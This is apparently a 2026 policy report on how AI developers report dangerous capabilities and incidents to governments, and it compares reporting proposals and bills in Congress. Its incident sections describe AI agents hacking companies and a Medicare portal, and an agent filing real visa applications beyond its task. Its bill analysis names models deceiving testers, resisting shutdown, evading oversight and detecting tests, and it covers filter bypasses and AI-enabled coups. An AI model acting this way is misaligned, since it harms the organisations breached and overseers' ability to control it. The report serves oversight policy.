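OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before the launch, and they asked the company, but did not order it, to start with a small group of users. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

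The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback on them. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

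Accounts conflict on whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. An unnamed White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. If the official is right, OpenAI could have ignored the request, but two weeks earlier it had seen Anthropic lose both its new models to an order.

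Critics see these decisions as an unofficial licensing system. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, said it had "no consistent rules". A company that is refused a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal, but here the government published no criteria, and customers left off the approved list had nowhere to complain. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes a related objection, that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. Still, the delay from a 13-day preview is minor if the tests find something serious, and the uncertain rules were a bigger problem.

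### How long it took to report incidents

Developers were quicker to show officials their models' capabilities than to report what the models had done wrong. In the table, the public disclosure dates for the first, second, fourth and fifth incidents come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The date of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April. Blank cells mark unknown dates.

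| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer discovers it | Notice to a government | Public disclosure by developer or government | Days from event to notice | Days from event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 21 July | | 8–10 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | | 91–120 if the first was in April |
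| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 | 97 |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | | | 18 September | | 110–140 |
| Meta's Muse breaches a company | | | | 5 August | | |

The Medicare case is the only one with a known date of notice to a government. GovAI reported that OpenAI also notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the date is not known.

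The Hugging Face attack became public fastest largely because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Google disclosed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and announced them nine days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident may have prompted the review, though the timing alone does not prove it.

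These figures probably understate the usual delay because they cover only incidents that came to light. An intrusion from the spring that is still undiscovered would have a longer delay than any in the table. The long delays are partly innocent, since a company cannot report something it has not noticed, but OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case continued after it had found the breach.

Sometimes nobody knows which developer should give notice. In September Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. If every developer waits until it is sure the agents were its own, the Canadian government may not be notified by any of them.

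### Unreleased models since October

There is little public evidence of what officials have heard since October about unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic told the State Department about a model in testing that had filed visa applications. The largest public disclosure was an essay Amodei published on 30 November, which announced that Anthropic was holding back some of its work. Reports of the essay tend to treat several decisions about different models as one.

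The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet trained. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the passage he quotes about paused releases does not give a six-week period.

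The difference matters to anyone preparing for these models. Anthropic's staff are already using a model that the company considers risky enough to restrict, but an official who had heard only about the six weeks would be worrying about one that does not exist yet and so cannot be used to break into anything.

Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted the training delay. He also gave details about safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An official would also need test results to judge whether the restricted model is dangerous. WPXI and Johnson mention no briefing on those results, though one may have happened privately. Anthropic's June promise of early access should cover such a model if it advances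 the frontier, but the promise is for testing before a broad release and sets no deadline for a model whose release the company has paused.

The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that investors could read about the delay five weeks before the essay. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, said the company had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The newsletter also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

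Outside evaluators could answer that objection. Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to several organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator with such access could publicly confirm when training starts, if its agreement with the company allows it.

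### How governments might misuse disclosure

When a developer tells its government about a dangerous capability, the government might misuse the information to punish a company it dislikes, attack other countries in secret or gain power at home.

The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic makes the first danger plausible and supports the Cato Institute's warning about letting the government help choose a model's first users. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House also ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools. By April a judge had blocked the label from taking effect during the company's lawsuit.

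The label is weak evidence that it is dangerous to tell the government about a model, because the department imposed it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it shows that officials were willing to use a security power in a dispute over something else. The June order is harder to interpret. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the administration and also had to restrict a model that month, which suggests that officials were worried about cyberattacks. But OpenAI received a request and kept some customers, while Anthropic received an order and lost them all. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, so the order may have been a response to that refusal rather than the older dispute.

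Staying silent would not have protected Anthropic, because the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers. A company that has told officials nothing also cannot easily explain to them why such a report is less alarming than it looks.

Secret military use is harder to detect. Defense One notes that American agencies already stockpile hacking tools for future use. Testing Mythos on classified American systems was defensive, and there is no public evidence that the agencies have attacked anyone with it. But the United States and its adversaries use some of the same software, so one flaw can expose both. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that an agency exploiting a flaw abroad would also have to defend against it at home. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle conflicts between the two goals.

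*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize power. It argues that this could happen because AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have traditionally needed. One route is exclusive access to powerful abilities such as hacking. Secret disclosure to a single office could create such access if the office could also use the model. The argument is about future systems, and no model of 2026 has come close to replacing an army.

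Not telling the government would not remove this danger, because the company alone would then have access. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company now had powerful ways to exploit almost every well-known software project.

### Telling several branches and limiting use

Developers could address these worries by telling several branches of government at once. If only the NSA knows about a model, it can use the model as it likes without anyone asking questions. Congressional committees that also know about the model can ask what the agency did with it and refuse to fund a use they oppose. This check will be stronger from January, when the Democratic majority elected in November takes over Congress, because the people being told will no longer mostly belong to the president's party.

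Warner disclosed a secret test in a public hearing, which let outsiders ask whether the government's systems were safe. But he also told foreign intelligence services that those systems had serious flaws, and he may have overstated the result. Companies could reduce the risk of overstatement by giving each branch of government the same written summary, without details of individual flaws, so that legislators could check a striking claim before repeating it.

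Telling Congress does not help a company that needs relief within days. A court can act faster, as the judge did over the supply-chain label, but only if the company has a legal right to enforce, and Executive Order 14409 does not create one.

Written limits on use could provide such a right. Before handing over access, a developer could have an agency agree to use the model only for testing, report the flaws it finds to the software's makers, and not pass the company's information to officials who award contracts. The Pentagon dispute is a discouraging precedent, because the department objected to Anthropic's written restrictions. But because the restrictions were in writing, the disagreement became public and a judge could consider it. With an unwritten understanding, the department might have gone ahead without telling the company.

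Anthropic's June 2026 commitments list what the company will give the government, but not what the government may do with it.

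## How should a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities be designed?

Developers of frontier models mostly decide for themselves what to tell officials and when. A reporting system would specify this in advance, along with who reads the reports and what they may do with them. Researchers have proposed several such systems since 2023, and a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would create one.

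### A clearinghouse for capabilities

The 2024 clearinghouse proposal is modeled on how security researchers handle software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and keeps the details quiet until a fix is ready. If the finder does not know whom to tell, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report on. The proposal would handle a model's dangerous capabilities similarly, preferably with a US government office as the coordinator.

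A report starts with a finder, who might be the developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder fills in a standard form that identifies the model, lists the tests and their results, and describes the safeguards, the response plan and the computing power used in training. Clearinghouse staff identify the type of danger, judge how urgent the report is and forward it to the working group of defenders for that danger. CISA would lead the group for cyberattacks, the health department would lead the group for biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration would lead the group for nuclear weapons. Every agency in the group gets the report at the same time, so none of them has to work out who else should know.

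The working group would then check the finding and act on it. It might use the model to look for flaws in the software that runs power stations, or ask companies that make DNA to screen their orders more carefully. If hundreds of lives were at risk, the president and the National Security Council would also be told. To judge urgency, the clearinghouse would adapt a scheme CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the response they need instead of scoring their technical severity.

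Dangerous AI abilities are only partly like software flaws. A software flaw stops being dangerous once its maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, but an ability that one developer has found will probably appear in other developers' models whatever defenders do. The clearinghouse can therefore only give defenders time to prepare, and that time lasts only until attackers know about the ability and can get a model that has it. For cyber abilities this may be a matter of months, given how closely models with downloadable weights follow closed ones.

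The proposal drew on interviews with 66 experts, but nobody has tried it. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 is narrower, since it deals with individual software flaws.

Earlier, in 2023, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed that developers of large models share information about those models with the UK government. Britain never made this a legal duty, but the American proposal drew on their work for its list of what a report should contain.

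### Sharing with experts and competitors

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share some information only with governments and some with outside experts and other developers as well. In their cybersecurity example, only governments would get lists of the training data, the hardware, the data centre locations and the known flaws in the developer's own software. Governments, experts and participating developers would all get evidence that a model can find software flaws, write malicious programs or copy itself, along with full reports of any theft of model weights.

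Companies would have a reason to join because only developers that contribute reports would receive them. A company worried about its reputation could withhold its name from competitors and experts, though not from the government. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess the name from the tests described. They also suggest that companies pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith.

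Kolt and colleagues leave open when a developer should report. A fixed deadline, such as a number of weeks before release, is easy to apply but would miss a model that stays inside the company. A capability threshold would cover that model but is harder to define. They also warn that if developers must disclose their test results, some may test less rigorously.

### National security cases

Ortega (2025) proposes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with test results to support each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would then count as an incident to be reported.

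For instance, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then discover that someone is using it to prepare such an attack. The developer would have to report this even if no blackout followed. Ortega compares his rule with the OECD's definition of an AI hazard, which covers events that could plausibly lead to serious harm. Staff with no knowledge of power grids or water plants may be unable to judge this quickly, but they can look up what their company claimed.

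The developer would have 24 hours to report. American laboratories have the same deadline when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is. A government agency would help contain the damage. It could then investigate, with access to the model and the company's records, and order all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

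Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on the grid. A developer learns that someone has used its model to write deceptive messages to the grid's employees, and telephones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid's operator and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts investigating the cause and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's safety filter. It then requires developers to test their models against that trick before release.

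The system would give developers a reason to write vague safety cases, because a developer that claims little has little to report. Ortega suggests that officials could review each case before release to ensure it includes broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A bigger problem in late 2026 is that his proposal covers only models the public can use. He notes that developers could write safety cases for internal models too, but does not work out how.

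### The AI Incident Reporting Act

In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). His office complained in its announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the United States has no clear and formal way of learning when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. Once a covered developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, it would have seven days to report it.

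| Clause | What the developer must report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model tries to evade oversight, deceive testers, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Exempt in some tests |
| B | Someone steals the weights or comes close to it, or the model tries to copy them out | A failed theft must have had a credible chance |
| C | The model could seriously help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure | Must be able to threaten national security or public safety |
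| D | The model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research | Developer must know or reasonably believe that the implications could be serious |
| E | The model could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Must help people who could not otherwise do it |
| F | A near miss involving any of these | Only if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it |
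| G | Anything else that Commerce adds by regulation | Must relate to serious harm |

H.R. 9477 is unusual because clauses C, D and E require a report on what a model can do, even if the model has not misbehaved and will never be sold. Executive Order 14110 had a similar requirement until Trump revoked it.

Clause A exempts behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, provided the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act the same way in use. For example, testers might tell a model that they are about to shut it down, to see whether it resists. Without the exemption, the developer would have to report every test that provoked the behaviour. But the developer decides whether the result suggests that the model would behave this way in use, which is hard to judge when a model may detect that it is being tested. The exemption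 does not apply to clause C, so the developer must still report a hacking ability found in a test.

OpenAI's agents were also in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The test was not designed to make them break into a real company, so the exemption would probably not have applied. OpenAI would have had until 27 July to report the attack, whereas California officials saw no duty under state law to report it.

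Clause F covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm. A developer would have to report a model that explained how to build a weapon to a user who lacked the skill to follow the instructions, but would not have to report a case where its filter blocked the answer. This limits the number of reports and focuses them on safeguards that failed, but officials would not hear about a filter that only just holds against repeated attacks.

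The list might not cover one recent incident. Hoefer explains how an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form online and used that. The model did not deceive anyone or break into anything, so Commerce might have to add such incidents under clause G before the bill covered them. The voluntary federal definition of a control incident fits better because it covers uninstructed actions.

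The report would describe what happened, when the developer discovered it, any known causes and what it could mean for security. The developer could leave gaps and fill them in later. The Commerce Department would then inform ten people in Congress, within 48 hours if the report concerned an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. They are the speaker, the House minority leader, the two party leaders in the Senate, the chairs of the House committees on Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence, and the chairs of the Senate committees on Commerce, Energy and Intelligence. Unlike the eight leaders who are told about covert actions, the ten include no senior minority members of committees, so a party that controlled both houses would hold eight of the ten places.

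Under the bill, Commerce could demand records, summon witnesses and impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI had told Commerce on the same day as Australia, it would have been at least 22 days late and could have faced a penalty of $44 million. The bill would not let Commerce test a model or require its approval before a release.

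### Other bills in Congress

Most of the other federal proposals came from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published for comment on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would require large frontier developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents. The draft also included independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act took over most of its rules on catastrophic risk.

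Unlike H.R. 9477, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

| Bill | What triggers it | Who acts or is told | Deadline for reports | Last known action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Capabilities, incidents and near misses | Commerce, then ten people in Congress | 7 days, less for urgent risks | Sent to a House committee on 25 June |
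| Great American AI Act (draft) | Critical safety incidents | Federal government | 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety incidents | Federal government | 72 hours | Sent to two House committees on 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model that the government considers too risky | Federal government | Mainly a power to intervene | Unveiled in July |

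None of these bills seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the bill's only sponsor in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved parts of the Obernolte package but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. But Congress had not reached a consensus by early December, and any bill it has not passed by January will lapse.

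A separate bill would make reporting voluntary. It would have NIST collect reports of AI flaws and failures in a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The database could help engineers learn from one another's mistakes, but a company that found something alarming could keep it to itself.

A new federal law could also leave officials knowing less than they do now. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. If Congress replaced California's duty to report on internal models with a rule about reporting incidents, no American official would have a legal right to hear about a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident.

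### Thirty days with a dangerous model

Suppose that on day 0 a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The middle column of the table assumes that H.R. 9477 is in force and covers the model, and that the developer takes all the time the bill allows. The 2024 proposal sets no deadlines, so the right-hand column assumes that everyone acts promptly.

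| Day | H.R. 9477 | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seven days begin | The developer tightens security around the model |
| 2 | No outsider needs to know yet | The clearinghouse receives a report |
| 3 | No change | The cyber working group, led by CISA, receives it |
| 7 | Commerce must have a report | CISA has confirmed the result and alerts the National Security Council |
| 9 | Ten people in Congress know, if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Agencies responsible for power, water and other services are planning their response |
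| 14 | CISA and the NSA know, if Commerce has chosen to tell them | The developer and agencies use the model to find flaws, and tell the makers of the software |
| 30 | If the risk is not imminent, the ten may still not know | Repairs are under way, but Congress may not know |

Under H.R. 9477, when the ten people in Congress are told depends largely on whether Commerce considers the risk imminent. Commerce could reasonably decide that a model locked inside a company is not an imminent danger. The ten might then hear nothing until day 37, by which time the company's staff might have been using the model for weeks.

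A more serious weakness of the bill is that it doesn't require anyone to tell the people who would make the repairs. Commerce may choose to share a report with other agencies, but the bill provides no way of passing it to software makers. The 2024 proposal gets the warning to defenders much sooner but gives Congress no part in the process. These gaps would be easy to close together, because a clearinghouse could send Congress a short notice on the day it forwards a report to a working group.

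On day 30, America's allies and other developers might know nothing under either system. Those developers' own models may be a few weeks away from the same ability. The 2024 proposal lists both groups as possible recipients but does not guarantee that anyone will tell them. The public would not know either, which is reasonable while repairs are under way.

The other systems would do even less in this example. Ortega's would not apply, because the developer has not released the model and so has not had to write a national security case. A rule that covers only incidents would not apply until something went wrong.

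The developer might also break the rules by not reporting. The 2024 proposal would let an employee report directly to the clearinghouse, with legal protection against retaliation. H.R. 9477 relies on fines and demands for records, which work only if Commerce already suspects something.

### Reporting capabilities, incidents or failed safeguards

Capability reports arrive early enough for defenders to prepare, but it is hard to define what belongs in them. Many of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague definition leads cautious companies to report everything and lets others decide that their own results do not count. H.R. 9477 would require a report on any model that "could materially enable" serious cyberattacks. By late 2026 this might describe every frontier model, so Commerce would need a more demanding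 threshold. It could, for example, require a report when a model takes over a simulated network like the one the UK AI Security Institute used in December.

A reporting rule triggered by dangerous capabilities also needs to require testing. H.R. 9477 applies when a developer knows or reasonably believes that its model has a dangerous capability, and a developer that never looks for one may not know. The bill does not require tests, so it could discourage them, as Kolt and colleagues feared. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by making companies submit to outside reviewers.

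Nuclear regulators also require companies to report failed safeguards, and a similar rule would suit AI. Ortega describes a 2024 report from a nuclear plant in Connecticut where the secondary containment, a barrier that helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, was not working for eight hours. The company had to report the failure even though there was no sign of a meltdown. An AI developer could likewise report that the system monitoring its most capable model had been off for eight hours, or that testers had defeated a filter it was relying on. It is easier to tell whether a safeguard has failed than whether an ability is dangerous, and the developer can report the failure before anyone gets hurt.

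A good system would probably use all three triggers, with different deadlines. An agent loose in someone else's network needs to be reported by telephone within hours. A failed safeguard might need a report within three days. A week is reasonable for reporting a new capability in a well-guarded model, because the developer needs time to repeat the test.

### One office or several

If there is a single office, anyone who finds a dangerous capability knows where to report it, and companies need only one form. But one office can hold a report without acting on it, as Briggs did with the British findings on the atomic bomb. If one office overlooks one serious report in five, two offices that review the same reports independently will both overlook only one in 25.

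Each extra office also adds people who could leak a report. The 2024 proposal planned for a clearinghouse of 15 staff. At the 1% annual leak rate per person assumed in earlier examples, the chance that at least one of them leaks a report within a year is about 14%. If they forward it to 40 people in other agencies, the chance rises to about 42%. The staff usually have to share the information anyway, because they cannot protect something like a power grid themselves, so designers need to decide what the report should contain.

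Which office receives the reports also matters. The 2024 proposal considered CISA, the Department of Energy and two parts of the Commerce Department: the bureau that runs export controls and the testing centre that is now CAISI. Companies might speak more freely to the testing centre because it is not a regulator. H.R. 9477 gives the reports to the secretary of commerce, whose department issued the June order against Anthropic. A company might hesitate to tell that department that its safeguards had failed.

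### What officials may do with a report

The use restrictions in H.R. 9477 are meant to reassure companies by limiting what a government may do with reported information. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. The information would be exempt from public records laws, and the same limits would apply to any agency that received it from the Commerce Department.

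A company could not escape responsibility for an accident just by reporting it, because courts could still use evidence from other sources. The Commerce Department could also use a report to enforce the reporting rules. The exception most likely to cause disputes allows any agency to use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety.

Suppose a company reports that testers have defeated every safeguard on a model due for release next week, and Commerce uses its existing powers to block the release. The company would argue that Commerce was using the report to regulate, while Commerce would argue that it was preventing a risk. The bill does not settle who would be right, which a company would want to know before deciding whether to report.

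Ortega's system needs nearly the opposite rule, because his agency must be able to order changes based on what it learns. One compromise is to separate investigation from regulation, as aviation does. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes new safety rules. After the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, for instance, the FAA made airlines use more experienced co-pilots. An AI clearinghouse could publish what it had learned without naming companies, and a regulator could write rules for the whole industry. The company that reported the problem would have to follow the new rules along with its competitors, but would not be punished for reporting it. Congress would need to amend H.R. 9477 to make clear that its ban on using reported information to regulate allows this.

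All these restrictions protect the company, but none protect people whom the government might harm with a newly reported ability. Commerce could pass a report to intelligence agencies, and no clause would prevent one of them from asking for the model and using it to break into foreign networks. The 2024 proposal mentions written agreements that could help, like those the Department of Homeland Security already makes with companies. In these agreements, the government promises to use the information only for stated purposes, such as defence. They do not need a new law, but they bind only the agencies that sign them.

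### A target for spies

A foreign intelligence service that gained access to a central store of reports would learn which models are most dangerous, who has them and which safeguards have failed. H.R. 9477 gives Commerce 180 days to write procedures for protecting the information, but it does not limit how much Commerce may collect.

The two research proposals of 2024 disagree about whether reports should include a model's technical details. Kolt and colleagues want governments to receive details of a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because officials cannot regulate a technology they do not understand. The clearinghouse proposal would keep these details out of reports, because a thief could use them to build a competing model.

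The case for the clearinghouse is stronger when it comes to warnings. To prepare for a model that breaks into networks, CISA doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. A regulator trying to predict what the next model will do may need to know more, but its experts could read the documents at the company's offices instead of keeping copies. The store should also leave out unpatched software flaws, which can be reported directly to the software's makers. A list of the flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview would be more useful to a spy than any description of the model.

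### Telling other developers

When one company discovers a dangerous capability, its competitors urgently need to know what to test for. But antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing this information, and it has already kept companies from discussing how to counter distillation. If two developers discuss what their unreleased models can do, they might also agree on when to release them, and a court could treat that agreement as a conspiracy against customers.

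In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar problem in cybersecurity by announcing that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally break antitrust law. The 2024 proposal suggests a similar assurance for AI, but acknowledges that the cases differ. Unlike a warning about a criminal's network address, which reveals little about its sender, a capability report reveals how far a company's research has got.

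Kolt and colleagues' plan to share reports only among developers that contribute them has the same weakness. It would regularly show the leading companies one another's progress and could exclude a small newcomer that has nothing to contribute.

A clearinghouse could avoid much of the difficulty by acting as an intermediary between the companies. It could tell every developer to test for a particular ability by a certain date, without saying which company had found it or how. The legal risk should be lower because the companies would not be making any agreement with one another. There are only a handful of leading developers, so the others might still guess where the warning came from, and they would learn that the ability was achievable. When they are only months behind anyway, this drawback seems smaller than the danger of several companies unknowingly releasing models with the same ability.

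### Who can read the reports

The government needs staff who understand reports well enough to act on them. The 2024 proposal estimated that the clearinghouse would cost about $8 million a year, mostly for salaries high enough to attract AI specialists, and would receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. These figures now look low. By October 2026 OpenAI alone had contacted more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and H.R. 9477 would also require reports on near misses.

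H.R. 9477 provides no money for this work. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISSI, the obvious choice within the Commerce Department to do it. That is ten times the centre's current budget, and would let it repeat a developer's tests instead of relying on the developer's account. Combining that budget with Moran's reporting duty would make both more useful.

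Reports about models that escape human control would be the hardest to assign to an agency. The health department has experts on pathogens and CISA has experts on network attacks, but no agency has long experience with AI agents that ignore their instructions. The 2024 proposal listed such cases as one of six categories and left them to the clearinghouse itself. Many of the serious incidents of 2026 were of this kind, so a clearinghouse set up today should hire specialists in loss of control first. It also needs a telephone line staffed at night, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.
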